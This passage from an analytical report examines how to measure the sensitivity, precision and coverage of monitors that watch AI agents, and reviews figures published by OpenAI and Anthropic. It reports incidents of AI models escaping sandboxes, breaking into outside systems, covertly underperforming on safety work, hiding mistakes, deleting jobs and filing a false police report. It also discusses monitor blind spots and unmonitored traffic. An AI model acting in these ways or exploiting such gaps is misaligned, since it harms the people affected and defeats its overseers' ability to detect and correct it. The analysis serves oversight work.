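The example is less convincing than it looks from these figures. The attacks in the dataset did not adapt to the detector, so the experiment tests a change in conditions rather than a strategic opponent. The choice between thresholds was also very close. Under the same assumptions, the original threshold has a worst-case cost of about 0.052, and it would have been chosen if Cárdenas and colleagues had assumed that 9% of attacks escape instead of 10%. They acknowledge that such limits are hard to estimate and that an overly pessimistic limit can lead to a poor threshold.

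In another example, the best rule is partly random. A detector in a wireless network catches 75% of misbehaviour and has a false alarm rate of 50%, and its opponents want it to make as many errors as possible. If the operator acts on every alarm, the opponents can cause an error rate of 50% by never misbehaving. If the operator acts on a random 80% of alarms, the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 40%, so the error rate is 40% however often the opponents misbehave.

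The company can also compare thresholds over a range of prevalences. The table shows the total daily cost, using the earlier costs of 5 dollars per review and 50,000 dollars per miss. The sensitivity of 81% is extrapolated.

| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% and 0.1% | $100,000 | $955,000 | $9.5 million |
| 90% and 1% | $100,000 | $550,000 | $5.1 million |
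| 95% and 5% | $275,000 | $500,000 | $2.8 million |

The last threshold is a reasonable choice even if the company doesn't know the prevalence. At worst it costs $175,000 a day more than the best alternative, while the middle one could cost $2.3 million more. The range of possible prevalences needs an upper limit, because if all traffic could be misbehaviour, the worst-case rule would be to flag everything. The table also assumes that agents don't switch to a strategy that the monitor detects less often. To allow for that, the company would recalculate the table with worst-case sensitivities.

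### Random review and repeated attempts

Random review sets a minimum chance of detection that doesn't depend on the monitor. If reviewers read a random share of unflagged trajectories, then:

overall sensitivity = sensitivity + (1 − sensitivity) × share reviewed × reviewer sensitivity

Suppose an agent finds a strategy that the monitor never flags. If the company reviews a random 5% of unflagged traffic and its reviewers recognise 80% of positives, the overall sensitivity is 4%. By the inspection-game formula, this deters misbehaviour if the agent's loss when caught is more than 24 times its gain when not caught. With only 50 random reviews a week among seven million trajectories, the loss would have to be at least 140,000 times the gain. Random review guarantees a minimum sensitivity only if the agent can't predict which trajectories will be selected and can't deceive the reviewers.

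Even a low sensitivity can be useful if an agent misbehaves repeatedly. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of n is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

At a sensitivity of 30%, the chance of detecting at least one attempt is 83% over five attempts and 97% over ten. With random review alone, which detects 4% of attempts, the chance is 87% over 50 attempts. This calculation is most useful when the harm requires several steps that the monitor can each detect, because one alarm may then come in time to stop it. If every attempt does harm on its own, at 30% sensitivity an agent succeeds 2.3 times on average before the first detection.

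But misses are rarely independent, because an agent that repeats a strategy also repeats whatever made the monitor miss it. Suppose an agent picks one of two equally likely strategies and keeps using it. The monitor catches one strategy 60% of the time and never catches the other, so its average catch rate is still 30%.

| Attempts | Independent, 30% each | Same strategy each time, 60% or 0% |
|---|---|---|
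| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

In the last column, the chance of detection never exceeds 50%, however many attempts the agent makes. Random review would raise it further, because the company draws a new sample each time. If review has a 4% chance of catching each attempt, an agent using the strategy that the monitor can't detect has a 34% chance of being caught after ten attempts and 56% after 20. These figures assume that reviewers' misses are independent. If reviewers consistently fail to recognise the strategy, more attempts won't make detection more likely.

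## What do the monitoring figures published by AI companies show?

The company in the running example can count its own trajectories, flags and reviews, but outsiders depend on what AI companies publish. Few of those figures can be used in the formulas above. Some measure coverage (the share of trajectories that a monitor reads) or delay (the time between misbehaviour and its detection). Others are flag rates, or sensitivities for one stage of a longer pipeline.

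Coverage matters because a monitor can't flag a trajectory that it never reads:

overall sensitivity = share of positives in monitored traffic × pipeline sensitivity

The first factor can be much lower than the monitored share of all traffic. Suppose the company's monitor covered 90% of trajectories, but half of the misbehaviour happened in experimental setups that it didn't cover. With a pipeline sensitivity of 90%, the overall sensitivity would be 50% × 90% = 45%.

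### OpenAI's alert counts

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor had processed tens of millions of trajectories. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, none triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them during red-teaming, in which staff provoke misbehaviour on purpose.

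These counts imply a false positive rate of at most about 0.01% for moderate alerts, since these came to 1 in 10,000 trajectories even if "tens of millions" means only 10 million. The language-model monitors compared earlier had rates of 0.9% to 5.6% on their test sets. But the lower rate means little without the monitor's sensitivity at the same severity.

The counts aren't enough to calculate that sensitivity. If 400 of the alerts came from ordinary work and all of them were justified, there could have been 444 positives and a sensitivity of 90%, or 40,000 positives and a sensitivity of 1%. Precision is also unknown, because it depends on how many of the alerts from ordinary work were justified.

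The absence of highest-level alerts is similarly ambiguous. For 10 million trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 severe positives if the monitor catches all of them, 6 if it catches half, and 300 if it catches 1%. The rule gives no bound for a kind of scheming that the monitor can't detect.

The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported, though these may all have been obvious. Even for obvious cases, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate would be 69% to 100%. With a hundred, it would be 96% to 100%.

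### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a four-layer system. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives the details.

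Probes with a lenient threshold read the model's activations first. A language model then examines what the probes flag, including the monitored agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case and can read the monitored agent's full history and run code to do so. For sensitive work, another automatic investigation compares the transcript with network logs to determine whether to alert a person.

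The language model also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. OpenAI could use this audit sample to estimate what the probes miss. Frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the language model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026). The 5% sample doesn't cover them, so to estimate misses there, OpenAI would need to sample the traffic that the language model cleared.

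OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This measures the delay on a single positive, which OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the system. One detection in one attempt gives an exact interval for sensitivity of 2.5% to 100%. The original failure was also one of coverage, because OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations.

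A case in September is better evidence because the monitors detected it as it happened. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI doesn't publish a precision figure, but its rules for paging staff show that false alarms are a practical problem. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from internal Codex traffic don't page anyone, and the rest page staff only during working hours, so one raised at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours if work resumes at 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would shorten the delay, but every false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt legitimate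 work.

Diario TI notes that OpenAI gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI reports only that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because it had optimised the prompt for Sol. Without false positive rates, we can't tell whether Sol is better at recognising misbehaviour or just flags more. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes a November 2026 report in which OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra covertly underperforming on safety research, which the monitors had not flagged as misalignment.

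OpenAI also publishes individual cases under the policy in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One of the first six cases includes a rate. GPT-5.6 Sol left notes about hiding mistakes or inventing missing data in about 2% of the summaries it wrote for itself during training. The rate is per summary, not per trajectory. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, OpenAI cautions that the six cases are examples and don't measure how often misalignment occurs.

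### Anthropic's detection rates

Of these disclosures, only Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives numerical sensitivities. It covers the monitoring of Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic's staff use. A prompted Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic calls the supervisor, looks for misaligned actions. Anthropic tested the supervisor on four small sets of positives. Two came from outside Anthropic, one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and one from junior researchers working with the safety organisation Apollo Research.

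| Test positives | Flagged | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trajectories with subtle attacks | 91% of 187 | 86%–95% |
| Simple red-team trajectories from AISI | 100% of 37 | 91%–100% |
| Red-team trajectories from the Apollo Research group | 98% of 46 | 88%–100% |
| Real trajectories edited by hand | 5 of 5 | 48%–100% |

Anthropic calls this an early pilot evaluation. The edited real trajectories are probably the most realistic, but there are only five, which is too few to show much. Older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the tool results in the first set and the trajectories in the second. A newer agent might misbehave in ways that are harder to recognise, so there could be a spectrum effect.

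The rates apply only to the supervisor, which flags about 10,000 cases a week. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removes common kinds of false alarm, and another program summarises the remaining cases. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, which had risen to about 50 transcripts by the time of the Claude Mythos Preview report. Anthropic did not evaluate the classifier that removes false alarms, so nobody outside the company can tell how many real cases it discards.

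A supervisor that catches 91% of positives can therefore be part of a much less sensitive system. Suppose half of all positives occur in trajectories that the supervisor reads, the classifier keeps 90% of those flagged, the summaries lead the researcher to open half of the remaining ones, and the researcher recognises 80% of those. The overall sensitivity is then:

0.5 × 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%

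Only the 91% comes from Anthropic. The other four values are invented, and different ones could give a result anywhere from almost zero to about 91%.

Anthropic writes that neither the supervisor nor employees found any action that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it was worried about. If this is right, almost none of the 10,000 weekly flags concerned serious sabotage, though many may have concerned smaller offences. The 20 transcripts alone are weak evidence for this claim. If they were a random sample of the flags and none was serious, up to 14% of all flags, or 1,400 a week, could still be serious. The classifier and summaries should direct the researcher to the worst cases, which would strengthen the evidence by an amount that depends on how well they work.

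A real incident suggests that the supervisor's test figures may be too favourable for some kinds of misbehaviour. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which compares the three companies, reports METR's analysis of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. Some of the actions were presumably harmless, so these flag rates are not sensitivities, but the difference is very large. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. A monitor that accepts this explanation is unlikely to raise an alarm, and could miss every action in a trajectory for the same reason.

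### Incidents outside the monitored traffic

In February, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees. Its actual coverage is higher, because each time it runs, it reads every action in the trajectory, not just the latest one. The same published coverage can correspond to very different sensitivities, depending on how its runs are sampled. If it runs on a random 10% of actions, a bad action followed by 19 others has an 88% chance of being in a transcript that the supervisor reads. If it runs on every action in a random 10% of sessions, the chance is only 10%.

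Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, includes a much lower coverage figure. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic monitored only 0.2% of one type of traffic, and all the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk had occurred in traffic of that type. With a random sample of 0.2%, even a perfect monitor would have an overall sensitivity of 0.2%. A model would have to misbehave in about 350 trajectories before there was a 50% chance of sampling at least one of them.

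In another incident in the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started further agents, which were also unmonitored, and Anthropic found out from the damage after one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

OpenAI's monitoring has also had gaps. In March, the company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research later tested the system as it stood on 21 July. Diario TI reports their finding that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures cover different months and may define traffic differently, but the comparison shows that actual coverage can fall well short of intended coverage, a gap that planted positives would reveal.

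These incidents don't prove that misbehaviour is more common in unmonitored traffic. Monitors may stop misbehaviour before it becomes serious enough to publish, so published incidents would come disproportionately from unmonitored traffic. That traffic also included evaluations in which developers had deliberately removed safeguards. Either way, an operator should measure coverage separately for each type of work and focus most on those where an agent could do the most damage.

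Both companies have since extended their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, reports that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI's coverage can be entered in the formula as 100% if the monitoring works as intended, but Anthropic's "most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%.

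### Searching old transcripts

A company can also run a new monitor on stored records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after discovering that its models had accessed real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth came to light in August, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January.

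The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review. This flag rate is almost exactly the first stage's false positive rate for serious incidents, because those incidents were so rare. At 50 transcripts a week, people would need about 3,500 years to read the flagged transcripts, so the second stage had to be largely automatic. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one per 120 million. The prevalence per transcript is higher, because one incident can involve several transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the same company's website in four separate runs.

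The search's sensitivity can't be calculated from its results, because nobody knows which incidents it missed. Only incidents that Anthropic had found in other ways could be used to test it. Even if all three earlier incidents qualified and the search flagged all of them, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 29% to 100%.

Anthropic's August report also describes a search for misuse by contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The fault had also switched off logging of suspicious exchanges, so Anthropic had to search the original transcripts.

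The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not given |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 |

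Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. If they judged correctly, precision was zero for the 62 transcripts from other work. They reviewed only 30 of the 378 red-team transcripts, and finding nothing in those 30 is compatible with up to about 34 cases of misuse among the 378. The red-team label doesn't rule out bad intentions either, because Anthropic writes that one of its vendors could probably have hired a threat actor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

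Sonnet 5 flagged about 9 transcripts per million exchanges. Such a low rate can mean that dangerous requests were rare or that Sonnet 5 missed most of them. Anthropic could use the red-teaming to find out which. Some of those conversations deliberately asked for dangerous information, so the share of these known positives that Sonnet 5 flagged would estimate its sensitivity. The 378 flagged red-team transcripts give the numerator, but Anthropic would also have to count the known positives that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

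Both searches also show how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed. The January incident took about seven months to find. In another case, which Diario TI reports from The Hacker News, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. METR's October review of the August report also found that human review lagged by days. Delays can be measured only for cases that are eventually detected, so OpenAI's much shorter figure of 15 minutes in September is hard to compare with these. A company that never discovered its slowest cases would report shorter delays than one that searched its old records and found them. Delays for planted positives would be easier to compare, as long as each company also reported how many it never detected.

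### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI concludes that the information published by OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't allow outsiders to assess how effective their offline monitoring is. Its main criticism of Anthropic is that a detection rate for the supervisor doesn't reveal how many attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. It recommends that companies report:

1. the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
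2. the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human reviewers
3. the share of those that the reviewers escalate
4. the time between an attack and its detection

The fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might carry out, because otherwise the second and third figures are uninformative.

Later disclosures partly meet the first recommendation. OpenAI now lists the types of traffic it monitors, and for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra it claims to cover every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. Anthropic said in its August report that it monitors most high-risk internal use, but according to Diario TI the report doesn't give percentages. OpenAI has done more on the fourth recommendation. It reports a usual delay of up to 15 minutes for its highest-priority alerts, while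 Anthropic's published delays come from individual cases. Using recorded incidents, as OpenAI does, makes tests more realistic, but an incident the developer has already studied is an easier test than a new one.

Neither company appears to have published the second or third figure, though both would be relatively easy to measure. A company could insert 200 synthetic attacks into its pipeline over several months without telling the reviewers. If 120 reached the reviewers and they escalated 90, the pipeline's sensitivity to such attacks would be 45%, with an interval from about 38% to 52%.

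Even if a company followed all five recommendations, outsiders could not calculate its precision, because they would also need the number of flags from ordinary traffic and the share that reviewers confirmed as real. The three measures Google DeepMind has proposed for its own monitoring, which Diario TI lists as coverage, detection and response time, also leave out precision. The omission matters because a company can raise its detection rate for synthetic attacks by flagging more traffic. Reviewers would then spend more of the same 20 or 50 reviews a week on false alarms.

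Publishing some of these figures also carries a risk, because a model could learn from them which types of work its developer rarely monitors. Independent evaluators with access to confidential data could check the figures without publishing all of them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that such evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, including that monitors cover all internal deployments and would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. The public would still depend on what the developer allowed the evaluators to report. In METR's reviews of both companies, the developer could remove information it considered confidential.

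The companies may not know all the missing values themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The table lists what an outsider would need to calculate sensitivity and precision, and what the two companies have published.

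| Figure | Needed for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trajectories monitored, by type of deployment | Overall sensitivity | "All" or "most" for several types | At least 10% of edits and commands for over 90% of staff (February); 0.2% for one type of traffic (August) |
| Share of realistic positives that the monitor flags | Overall sensitivity | Missing | 91% to 100% on small test sets |
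| Share of flagged positives that reach a person | Overall sensitivity | Missing | Missing |
| Share of those that reviewers recognise | Overall sensitivity | Missing | Missing |
| Positives found in a random sample of unflagged traffic | Sensitivity and prevalence | Missing, although OpenAI samples 5% of some traffic | Missing |
| Number of trajectories monitored | Flag rate | "Tens of millions" in five months | Missing for routine monitoring; 481 million in one search |
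| Number of flags from ordinary work | Precision | Fewer than about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months | About 10,000 a week before filtering |
| Share of those flags that reviewers confirm | Precision | Missing | Missing for routine monitoring; 0 of 62 in the contractor search |
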